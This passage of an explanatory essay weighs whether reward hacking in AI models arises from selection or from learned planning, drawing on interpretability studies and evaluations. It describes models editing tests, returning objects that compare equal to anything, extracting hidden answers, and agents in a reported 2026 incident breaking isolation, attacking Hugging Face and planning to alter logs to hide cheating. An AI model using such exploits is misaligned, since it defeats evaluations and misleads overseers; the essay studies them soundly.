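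William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The first results placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model to rule this out, but ended the collaboration when the next results violated a different physical law.

Ofria's first patch also failed. He gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one, so the organisms could no longer tell the two apart. Certain tasks sped up copying, and the organisms evolved to perform them only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and half of those that passed then copied themselves faster. Ofria finally succeeded by measuring each organism's copying speed in the normal environment and comparing it with that of its ancestors.

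Patches eventually work in many cases. Sims's creatures evolved realistic ways to move after he closed several loopholes, and GenProg later produced correct repairs. Selection favours the intended behaviour once it scores higher than the exploits the search can still reach. Designers sometimes try to speed this up by penalising whatever a detector flags as gaming, but this can favour exploits that the detector misses.

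### Where the parallel breaks down

The policy-gradient formula gives the change in an output's probability, whatever computation produced the output. Training would therefore reinforce an exploit that the network planned in the same way as one it found by chance. This means the formula's resemblance to the replicator equation is good evidence about how exploits spread, but not about how they begin.

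The population in this comparison is only the set of probabilities the network gives to possible answers. Sampled answers have no offspring, and the updated network generates the next batch. An exploit that has disappeared from the samples usually keeps a small probability and can return if its reward rises, whereas a lost mutation has to arise again before it can spread.

Training also has no equivalent of a lethal dose. At most, if it subtracts the average reward, each update makes a below-average output slightly less likely, which is more like a weak dose that slows the growth of sensitive bacteria.

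The largest difference is that all of a network's behaviours share the same parameters. Suppose the one-in-a-million exploit from earlier and a common exploit on another task both depend on a parameter that encourages shortcuts, and that reinforcing the common exploit raises this parameter enough to multiply the odds of both by 20. The rare exploit now has a probability of about one in 50,000, even though training has never rewarded it. The chance of missing it in 100,000 samples falls from 90% to about 14%.

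Bacteria have a partial equivalent in cross-resistance, in which a mutation that protects against one drug also protects against others, for instance by making the cell pump out many kinds of molecule. But in a network, every update can have such side effects, so unlike in the tables above, the probabilities of separate exploits do not change independently.

Finally, the variation is not blind, because earlier training on similar tasks has shaped the network's outputs. A new exploit might be a behavior carried over from one of those tasks. Or the network might compare possible actions by their likely reward, in which case it finds the exploit before selection has any output to act on.

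## The case that specification gaming comes from learned planning

A network that can predict how its output will be scored could find an exploit before training has rewarded one. GenProg found its empty-list exploit through random changes, but a programmer who read the test could have worked it out. On the planning view, modern networks find many exploits as that programmer would, by representing the task and the scorer, working out which outputs would score well, and choosing one.

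Planning makes exploits with several steps much more likely. The earlier exploit with three unusual actions came up only once in a billion attempts when the policy chose each action independently. Suppose instead that the network works out the exploit in one of every 100 attempts and then carries it out half the time. A single inference then leads to all three actions, so the network takes them once in 200 attempts, five million times as often. Training can reinforce the exploit almost from the start, even if the first two actions earn no reward on their own.

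The view requires both that training can build a network that plans and that such networks use planning to game their objectives. Researchers have tested the first claim by looking inside networks. The second is harder to establish, and most of the evidence comes from the networks' behaviour.

### What counts as planning

A strong chess move may come from calculation or from a habit of playing moves that look a certain way, so good play alone can't establish planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) argue that to count as planning, a network must form plans (sequences of possible future actions) and evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does.

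Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* why a network that represents a future output is not necessarily planning. A model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 does not plan, but an observer could probably read the next few numbers from its internal activity. They therefore say a language model plans only if its representation of a future word causes it both to produce that word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning).

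For example, a model given "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from outputting "Austin" later. This is backward planning only if the representation also makes the model output "is" first. That is unlikely, since "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

Hanna and Ameisen's definition does not require the model to compare alternatives, so a model can meet it without meeting the conditions that Bush and colleagues set. But to test for planning under either definition, researchers have to change the suspected plan inside the network and check whether the behaviour changes to match.

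### A network that plans its route

Bush and colleagues ran this experiment on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The agent can't pull a box, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The DRC network they used has no built-in model of the game and no built-in search, but it repeats its internal computation three times before each move. It learned to play through reinforcement learning over 250 million moves.

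To look for plans, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either could also predict "never". The probes received only the activity that the network stored for that square, yet they did far better than probes given the board itself.

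Across the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to build these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some levels, it first formed a short route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the extra computation made the internal routes match its later actions more closely.

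Bush and colleagues then tried to change the agent's plan. They designed 200 levels with a short and a long path to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long path for pushing a box to its target. The agent normally took the short path. They added the pattern for "never" to the network's activity on the short path, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. As a control, they added patterns of similar strength from random probes. The table shows the percentage of levels the agent solved by the long path.

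| Layer changed | Agent's path | Random control | Box's path | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

A habit of reacting to the visible board would not easily explain this result, because the board stayed the same while the agent took a worse path that matched the altered plan. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, since it comes mainly from examples of revised routes.

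The internal routes became readable during training at about the time the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time. Reinforcement learning had rewarded only the agent's play, so this is a clear case of a local search producing a planner. It is also a favourable case, because the network's activity is laid out to match the grid. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but left open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

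### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network processes each position once and assigns a probability to every legal move.

The researchers wanted chess positions in which habitual moves would fail. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept the roughly 22,500 that the network solved but a smaller, weaker version did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate. Sacrifices like this are common in the set.

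Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position that altered the best move without much affecting the weaker network. They ran the network on both versions and copied the activity for a single square from the altered run into the original one. If this made the network much less likely to choose the correct move, that square had carried information the network needed.

The square where the rook would land two moves later was unusually important. In the tenth of the network's 15 layers, copying the activity for the corresponding square in each puzzle lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, averaged only 0.55.

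The network also has a component that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first move. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting just one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights to zero had an effect as large as reducing a 50% probability to 18% or less. A separate probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

This is strong evidence that the network uses a future move to choose its current one, but Jenner and colleagues examined only the best line of play in each puzzle. Planning also involves comparing alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) provides evidence that the same network considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead. How it does so varies greatly with the position.

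*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analysis on puzzles that the network ultimately gets wrong, and concludes that learned preferences can override look-ahead. So even if a network can plan, a particular action may still come from these preferences.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Chess and Sokoban have fixed rules and a clear goal, whereas a language model learns mainly by predicting the next word. It could write a rhyming line by improvising until the last word and then looking for a rhyme. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that they expected the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to work this way.

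Researchers gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it answered with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began its answer. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers have matched to a concept. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead.

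Lindsey and colleagues then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases, and usually adjusted the rest of the line to fit. This meets Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of prompts, and that their published case studies are among the successes.

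Research on other models suggests that this kind of planning is less common, or at least harder to demonstrate, than one example might imply. Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, a model had to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", so it had to choose "an" before it wrote the noun. Only the largest model did this reliably, and the two smallest always chose "a". Setting the features for the planned noun to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases where the model had failed.

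The same models planned much less when writing verse. The larger ones rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme early, but Hanna and Ameisen found that they did not write the rest of the line to lead up to it.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that probes can easily overstate how much a model plans. Ma and Rui could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, and more clearly in larger ones. But when they changed the activity there, they found that only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model relied on it. The others continued to rely on the rhyme word in the first line, and the information at the line break had almost no effect on what they wrote.

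*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, so results also depend on how researchers define and measure a plan. Choosing a rhyme takes only modest planning, because the model has to plan just a few words ahead and does not have to predict how anyone will score the poem.

### Tests with no honest solution

None of these experiments showed a network gaming its objective. They make it plausible that learned planning produces exploits, but we also need evidence from networks that do exploit a scorer, preferably on tasks where training had not already rewarded the exploit.

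Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created such tasks in *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests in two collections of programming problems so that they contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions may ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. The model is told to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so it can pass only by cheating.

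On SWE-bench, which consists of repairs to real software, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks when one expected value in the tests was wrong and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter problems, it cheated on only 2.9% of tasks with a wrong value. The wording of the instructions also had a large effect in some settings.

The contradictory tests show what a planner might have to work out. Suppose one test requires f(2) to equal 4 and another requires it to equal 5. A program can pass both by counting how many times it has run and returning 4 the first time and 5 the second, or by returning an object that compares as equal to anything. Models used both tricks, and also wrote exceptions for particular tests or edited the tests.

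GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of their successful cheats on these tasks. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs. The range of methods the OpenAI models used fits the view that they worked out an exploit to suit the problem. The other models' preference for one method looks more like a habit, though editing the tests may also be the easiest plan.

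The altered tests were new, so training is unlikely to have rewarded these exact answers, but it may have rewarded the same tricks on other faulty tests. A model that has learned to add an exception whenever a test fails could do the same here without predicting anything about the scorer.

When Zhong and colleagues let models submit up to ten times and told them which tests had failed, the average cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%. Trial and error within a task therefore contributed to the cheating, but most of it did not depend on repeated submissions.

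More capable models generally cheated more, as one would expect if exploits require planning. But the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, so capability does not fully explain how often models cheat. A model may be able to find an exploit and still not use it.

### A time horizon that depends on cheating

Models also game tests that nobody designed to tempt them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported cases of this in several leading models in June 2025. In one case that Zhong and colleagues mention, o3 replaced the function that the scorer used to get the time. METR found cheating in about 30% of o3's runs on one set of research tasks but in fewer than 1% on a larger set. METR thought much of the difference arose because o3 could read the entire scoring code in the first set. The planning view predicts more cheating when a model can see the scoring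 code, although a learned habit of looking for weaknesses in visible code would have the same effect.

A year later, cheating made one of METR's main measurements nearly unusable. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) obtained about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities.

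The evaluator had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to learn about tests it was not supposed to see. The second exploit has the structure of a plan, because the information was useful only for a later submission. But training can also reinforce the whole sequence if it ends in a reward, so the structure alone does not show how the model came to use it.

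METR also observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

### Agents that studied the scorer

The most detailed evidence that AI systems model a scorer comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks when many of them began to communicate with each other, although they were supposed to be isolated. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the messages and about 1,300 records of individual runs, including the agents' reasoning.

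The benchmark's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, and agents assigned those tasks usually started the search for a way to cheat. Within hours, the agents had found a general way to produce the required answers. They hesitated to use it because a paper about the benchmark had led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they had reached an answer. According to METR, OpenAI had not included that check, so the answers would probably have passed.

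The agents therefore spent days trying to get around an obstacle that did not exist. The attack was an attempt to learn about the scorer, and METR concluded that this seemed to be a stronger motive than stealing answers.

This is hard to explain as simple selection of rewarded outputs. Bacteria survive or die according to the drug present, and cannot hold back in anticipation of a second. The agents acted on a false prediction they had drawn from a text. Their parameters also stayed fixed during the evaluation, so any adaptation had to come from the agents' own computation and what they learned during their runs.

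Much of that learning was still trial and error. Agents tested ideas, dropped the ones that didn't work and shared the ones that did, so successful techniques spread among them much as useful variants spread through a population. But the agents also chose experiments based on what they expected to learn from them.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn more about the scorer. If training rewards each agent only for its own score, it should make such sacrifices rarer. The sacrifices also don't fit a plan to maximise one's own score, although some of the agents that made them thought they had little chance of succeeding anyway. METR attributes the cooperation partly to the agents' general inclination to help their peers.

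The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, and they could not run new tests on the main model involved. They relied heavily on AI systems to analyse the records, which were too long for people to read in full. The case for planning here depends largely on what the agents wrote in their reasoning and messages.

### Whether stated reasoning is the real cause

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they act or answer. A chain of thought that describes a scorer and a way to fool it suggests planning but doesn't prove it, because the written steps can misrepresent how the model reached its result.

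Lindsey and colleagues found a simple example when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the sum at about 92, while another computed its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned to explain addition from text written by people, separately from learning to add.

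That explanation came after the answer and played no part in producing it. A chain of thought that a model needs in order to solve a problem is better evidence. METR (2025) tested whether models revealed that they were using clues. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the chain almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to notice that the clue was being used.

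An exploit that takes many steps, such as learning about a scorer and then using that information, is likely to need written reasoning for the same reason. In the Hugging Face incident, agents also took on tasks described in other agents' messages, so it is unlikely that the messages were only stories about actions with some unrelated cause. For a short exploit, such as adding an exception for one test, the model may not need to write anything down, so its explanation is weaker evidence.

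Even when a model's written reasoning is accurate, some of it may be a learned habit. A model might write "the scorer probably checks only the output" because training rewarded runs that contained this sentence, rather than because it compared that possibility with others. Interventions like those used in Sokoban could help distinguish a prediction from a stock phrase, but the METR investigations did not include them.

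### Whether training selected the planner

Even if the model does plan against the scorer, training may have produced this behaviour by rewarding runs in which the model looked for exploits, just as it reinforces any other behaviour that earns reward. In that case, training selects a general method for finding exploits, which can also find new ones.

Suppose a network trains on 1,000 tasks, each with a different exploit that fools the scorer and earns 0.8 more reward than the intended solution. At first, the network looks for an exploit in 1% of its attempts. When it looks, it succeeds half the time and otherwise solves the task as intended, so looking earns 0.4 more reward on average. Under the replicator equation with a learning rate of 0.1, the network looks for an exploit half the time after about 115 steps. If each step uses a new task, training has rewarded at most 115 of the exploits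 by then, but the network has a 25% chance of finding and using the exploit in the next task, which is also new.

A habit tied to one exploit could not spread this way, because it would earn reward on only one task in 1,000. A varied set of faulty tasks should therefore favour a general ability to exploit scorers over a collection of fixed tricks. The example assumes that the network can already plan well enough to find half the exploits, and that looking for them carries no penalty.

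The Hugging Face incident may show a trace of such selection. Many agents wanted to alter the records of their actions so that the scorer would not notice how they had obtained an answer. But they seemed unconcerned that a scorer with access to those records might also read their chain of thought, which described the deception openly. METR is not sure why, but one explanation it considers is that OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so the models may have learned that scorers ignore them.

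## Evidence that separates selection from planning

If training can select a planner, signs of planning inside a network don't rule out selection, and an exploit that spreads under reward may still have started as a plan. The selection and planning accounts differ more clearly on how an exploit begins and how it responds when something changes. The table compares their predictions on five questions.

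| Question | Resistance-like selection | Learned planning |
|---|---|---|
| Does the exploit occur before any reward for it? | Yes, as a rare accident or an old habit | Yes, and the model can predict that it will score well |
| How many attempts precede the first success? | Many, whatever the model knows about the scorer | Few, if the model knows enough about the scorer |
| Does onset vary between repeated runs? | Widely, if the exploit is rare at the start | Little, if most runs can work the exploit out |
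| Does it carry over to a new scorer? | The old exploit continues until rewards change its frequency | The model adapts the exploit before any reward |
| Does it change when the model hears something different about the scorer? | Only if training has tied the exploit to certain wording | Yes, at once, and to fit the new information |

### Exploits before any reward

Training can reinforce an exploit only after it has occurred, so under both the selection and planning accounts, some exploits should occur before any has been rewarded. The accounts differ on whether the model understands those early exploits when it produces them.

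In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models an arithmetic puzzle as two program files. One file holds the numbers, the target and a space for the answer, and the other checks the answer. A model can solve the puzzle, but it can also change the target or rewrite the check so that it always passes. All eight models could therefore read the whole check. After reinforcement learning that rewarded passing it, only two had learned to cheat, and the other six had become better at arithmetic. In this experiment, being able to read the check was not enough for a model to learn to cheat, though the models were small and may have been unable to plan an exploit.

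The researchers then fine-tuned the six honest models on 15,599 solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the check, so about 1.2% of the examples (fewer than 200) were cheats. The fine-tuned models almost never cheated at first, but several learned to during reinforcement learning, and two of them cheated in more than 96% of cases in the final evaluation. One model with 8 billion parameters never did. In a separate experiment with 2,000 examples, a larger share of cheats made cheating start earlier.

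How a model cheated also depended on how it had learned to cheat. A model that had seen o4-mini's cheats nearly always rewrote the check, while one that had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone always changed the target. This looks like selection acting on whichever variant is available. The examples may also have taught the models that cheating was an option, but a planner that needed only this hint would have had no strong reason to copy the method.

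In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tested directly whether a model understood how it was scored. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems, scoring its solutions with an incomplete set of tests that three known exploits could fool. The model saw the problems but not the tests. At regular intervals, the researchers showed it a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the scorer would accept it, and why the scorer would accept a wrong one.

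The model's answers passed the researchers' threshold at about step 27 when it was asked to judge correctness, at step 47 when asked to predict the scorer, and at step 103 when asked to explain exploits. Sustained cheating, in at least a quarter of attempts, began at about step 164. The model could therefore often explain an exploit about 60 steps before it regularly used one.

At least some exploits seem to have earned rewards before the model understood them, which is the order expected from selection. In one published example from step 40, the model had already submitted an object that compares as equal to anything, and in its reasoning it described this as a correct solution. When it assessed a fixed set of cheating solutions, it defended 82% of them as correct at step 40 but only 14% at step 200, while the share it recognised as wrong rose from 11% to 74%. By the end of training, the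 model often used an exploit while stating that the exploit did not solve the problem.

### Attempts before the first success

If training only amplifies what a model already does, repeated sampling from the original model should produce the same behaviour. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test to correct answers in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

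Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the original models with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

A simple case shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the original model solves each problem in 0.5% of attempts. It then solves 0.5% of the problems with one attempt each and 72% with 256. Training raises the chance of success to 50% for half of the problems and reduces it to zero for the rest. The trained model solves 25% of the problems with one attempt each, but never more than 50%, however many attempts it gets. Training has made some successful answers common and eliminated others, much as selection does with variants in a population.

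Yue and colleagues also found that the original model assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability as the likelier of its own answers, though they checked this on only two problems. They acknowledge that random guessing would eventually find any answer if *k* were large enough. However, their *k* was at most a few thousand, and when they read the reasoning behind rare successes on a grade-school mathematics test, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems.

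Later work disputes the general conclusion. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks. They reported that it solved some problems that the original model failed to solve regardless of the number of attempts. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, and found that the trained model then kept its lead at large *k*. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of problems, called a curriculum, can also take a model beyond its starting abilities.

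These replies weaken the claim that reinforcement learning can only amplify abilities a model already has, but they don't show that planning is responsible for the new ones. Reward can build a new ability in steps without planning, as the bands of increasing antibiotic did with resistance in bacteria. The studies also concern correct answers, and an exploit may be easier or harder to reach than a correct answer.

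*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) counts attempts at an actual exploit. Each model played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games, and could cheat by finding the hidden solution. Three leading models often played several games before they first cheated, and after that they almost always cheated again. Two other models never cheated.

The delay suggests exploration, since a model that had worked out the exploit and was willing to use it could have done so in the first game. But the models' behavior changed suddenly after one success, whereas a rewarded output would spread gradually. Their parameters stayed fixed, so the change came from what they remembered. The experiment can't show whether the models failed to notice the exploit in the early games or noticed it but didn't use it.

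### A fluctuation test for training runs

Luria and Delbrück used the variation between bacterial cultures to infer when resistance arose. Repeated training runs could provide similar evidence, but no such fluctuation test seems to have been published, so the design below is a proposal.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides the closest existing data. It covers 325 training runs in which small Qwen models solved programming problems with an exploitable scorer. In most runs, a model could earn full reward by writing its own, easier tests. The paper defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the outputs were exploits.

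Onset varied considerably between runs that differed only in their random numbers. Across eight training set-ups with ten runs each, predicting the median onset of five runs from the median of the other five gave an average error of 24%. Models that cheated more often before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner. Taking more samples per problem could make onset earlier, as one would expect if a rare exploit must first turn up by chance during training.

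Deng and colleagues did not compare this variation with a selection model, but a rough prediction is easy to calculate. Suppose a run samples 256 outputs per step, the usual number in their experiments, and an exploit takes exactly 100 steps to spread once it has appeared. The wait for the first exploit then accounts for all the variation:

| Chance of the exploit per output | Average wait for the first exploit | Average onset | Standard deviation, as a share of average onset |
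|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 steps | step 104 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40 steps | step 140 | 28% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 391 steps | step 491 | 80% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,907 steps | step 4,007 | 97% |

Selection therefore predicts a wide spread only for rare exploits. A common one should take over at about the same time in every run.

The test also needs a control, because runs can diverge for reasons unrelated to discovery, such as noisy updates. As their control, Luria and Delbrück took several samples from one culture. The equivalent here is to copy a model in which the exploit already makes up, say, 1% of outputs, and train the copies separately. If the copies' onset times vary as much as those of the full runs, the variation did not come from the wait for the first exploit.

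Even a clear result would not rule out planning, because a model might only rarely have the insight that leads to an exploit. Researchers could distinguish a rare insight from a rare accident by including the scorer's code in the prompt for half the runs. If the model works out the exploit from the code, the exploit should appear earlier and at more similar times across those runs. If it arises by accident, the code should make little difference. Another group of runs could include code in the same style for a different scorer, to check whether seeing any test code triggers a habit.

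The original experiment also shows the risk of reading too much into variation alone. *Luria-Delbruck, revisited* (2017) fitted modern statistical models to the 1943 data. A mixed model, in which some mutations arose before the attack and others in response to it, fitted as well as the purely Darwinian one. On one of the two main data sets, neither model fitted well. A fluctuation test of training runs would probably have the same difficulty excluding a mixture of accident and planning.

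### A new scorer

Beigi and colleagues tested what happens when the scorer changes. At about step 180, when their model was cheating in 40% of attempts, they made several copies and continued training each with a different scorer, without telling the model. In three copies, the new scorer blocked two of the three exploits. After 60 more steps, the remaining exploit appeared in 49% to 61% of attempts, depending on the exploit, and accounted for most of the cheating.

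In each copy, the model became better at explaining the surviving exploit 12 to 17 steps before its use of that exploit increased by a similar amount. This is some evidence that understanding guided the switch. But all three exploits had earned rewards earlier in training, so selection could also have made an existing variant more common, like Exploit 2 in the earlier table. A stronger test would block all the known exploits and open one the model had never used.

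The researchers trained another copy with a scorer that rewarded only correct solutions. Cheating fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model could still explain exploits almost as well as before. When the researchers brought back the faulty scorer after 80 steps, cheating took 22 steps to return to 25%, compared with 164 steps to reach that level the first time.

Part of that difference comes from a head start, since 3% of attempts were still exploits. This may explain the whole difference, depending on how training amplifies rare outputs. A plain policy gradient fitted to the 22-step return would take 164 steps from an initial frequency of about 0.4%, which is plausible. For the same 164 steps, the replicator equation would require an initial frequency of about one in 150 million. The rapid return therefore suggests a retained ability but does not prove one.

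The best evidence that the model's understanding affects its behaviour is an experiment in which researchers removed the patterns of internal activity associated with judging solutions, predicting the scorer and explaining exploits. Cheating fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary programming fell only from 61% to 59%. The model also produced fewer honest solutions that passed the incomplete tests but failed some of the full ones, and more outright failures. The patterns therefore seem to help the model satisfy its scorer in general. The experiment did not test whether the model compares several actions before choosing one.

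Khalifa and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on the arithmetic puzzle also cheated on ordinary programming tests, for example by copying the expected outputs into the program. Something broader than a single memorised edit must have carried over. It could have been a general habit of taking shortcuts, which selection can produce through shared parameters, or an aim of passing the tests.

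### What the model hears about the scorer

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known experiment on this question, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, in November 2025. They gave a model information about several exploits, then trained it on programming environments from Anthropic's production training where those exploits worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to behave badly in situations unrelated to the programming tasks, for example by pretending to share its developers' goals and sabotaging safety research.

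In another version, researchers told the model during training that exploiting the scorer was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

The rewarded actions were much the same in both versions, so looking only at which outputs became more common can't explain the difference. What the model learns the exploit to be seems to matter. Cheating without permission defies the developers' wishes, and training may strengthen a general willingness to do that, whereas the same action is compatible with following instructions when it is permitted.

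The model cheated almost every time when it had permission, and it had also learned to cheat without permission. This is evidence that training can change something like a model's aims, but not that the model planned its exploits. If a model plans its exploits, new information about what the scorer checks should change which exploit it chooses.

Another, less interesting explanation is that the model ties whatever it learns to the training prompt and behaves differently when the prompt is absent. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work that attributes part of the effect to training with any fixed prompt. It also cites a finding that statements similar in form to an inoculation prompt can trigger bad behaviour even when they mean the opposite.

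But the meaning of the prompt matters too, according to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming solutions that cheated. The model cheated less afterwards when its training prompts had asked for cheating, and four unrelated instructions worked much worse. The study used supervised training on ready-made examples, so it does not show how a model discovers exploits.

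The most direct evidence on the fifth question is still the Hugging Face incident, where the agents held back because they wrongly expected a second check. A controlled version would keep a model's parameters fixed and give it different descriptions of the same scorer, some of them false. If the model plans, its exploits should fit the description it was given, even when this lowers its score. The descriptions would have to be unlike anything in training, because otherwise a learned association could produce the same result.

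### One reward and two ways of searching

Researchers can also keep the reward the same and change how training produces variants. Qiu and colleagues did this by comparing evolution strategies (ES) with GRPO on a task that rewarded short answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to the length of a correct answer. For "Name one primary color", where the reference answer was "Red", any three characters would have earned full reward.

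Some GRPO runs produced short strings of meaningless symbols when the KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from its original output probabilities, was zero or very small. Larger penalties prevented this. ES never produced such strings, even though it had no KL penalty. The averages in the table exclude the GRPO runs that produced them.

| Method | KL penalty | Nonsense in some runs | Average reward | Drift from the original model (KL divergence) |
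|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | yes | 0.867 | 0.861 |
| GRPO | 0.01 | yes | 0.871 | 1.354 |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | no | 0.911 | 1.591 |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | no | 0.881 | 1.384 |
| ES, smaller noise | none | no | 0.889 | 0.274 |
| ES, larger noise | none | no | 0.919 | 0.813 |

Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that GRPO samples every token at random, so it has many chances to find a symbol that earns reward, whereas ES adds noise to the parameters. The second is that ES favours broad optima, so an exploit that works only at one precise parameter setting would do badly. They present their wider explanation, that ES smooths a jagged reward landscape, as a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence.

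If they are right, the result favours selection over planning, at least for this simple exploit. Producing meaningless symbols requires no plan, and whether the symbols took over depended on how the search produced its variants. But the experiment used only one model with 7 billion parameters, two training prompts, eight test prompts and four runs per setting. An exploit that works over a wide range of parameters would not face the same obstacle under ES.

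The closest comparison from 2026, by Hoy and colleagues, only partly supports this account. On Countdown, ES again changed the model's outputs slightly less than GRPO did (drift of 0.21 against 0.38). But when they trained on several tasks in sequence, ES caused more drift on the other tasks. For example, training on mathematics shifted the chemistry outputs by 0.62 under ES and 0.01 under GRPO. They did not use the task that rewarded short answers, so the claim about nonsense still needs replication.

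### Language models as a source of mutations

Some systems explicitly combine selection and planning. In evolutionary code search, a language model rewrites a program, an automatic scorer tests the result, and the best versions go back to the model for further changes. Selection works as it did in GenProg, but the mutations are not blind, because the model can read the code and predict what a change will do.

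The Japanese company Sakana AI announced such a system, the AI CUDA Engineer, in February 2025. It wrote kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors, and the company reported that many ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard versions. Within days, outside users found that one kernel with a claimed speed-up of about 150 times was in fact roughly three times slower. Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in how the scorer handled memory, which sometimes let a kernel avoid the check for correct results.

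The kernel may have passed without the language model planning to trick the scorer. One user's tests suggested that it passed only when the reference program had run first and left the right answer in memory. A kernel that fails to write its own result could pick up that answer by accident. Because it does little work, it would also be very fast, and selection would strongly favour it.

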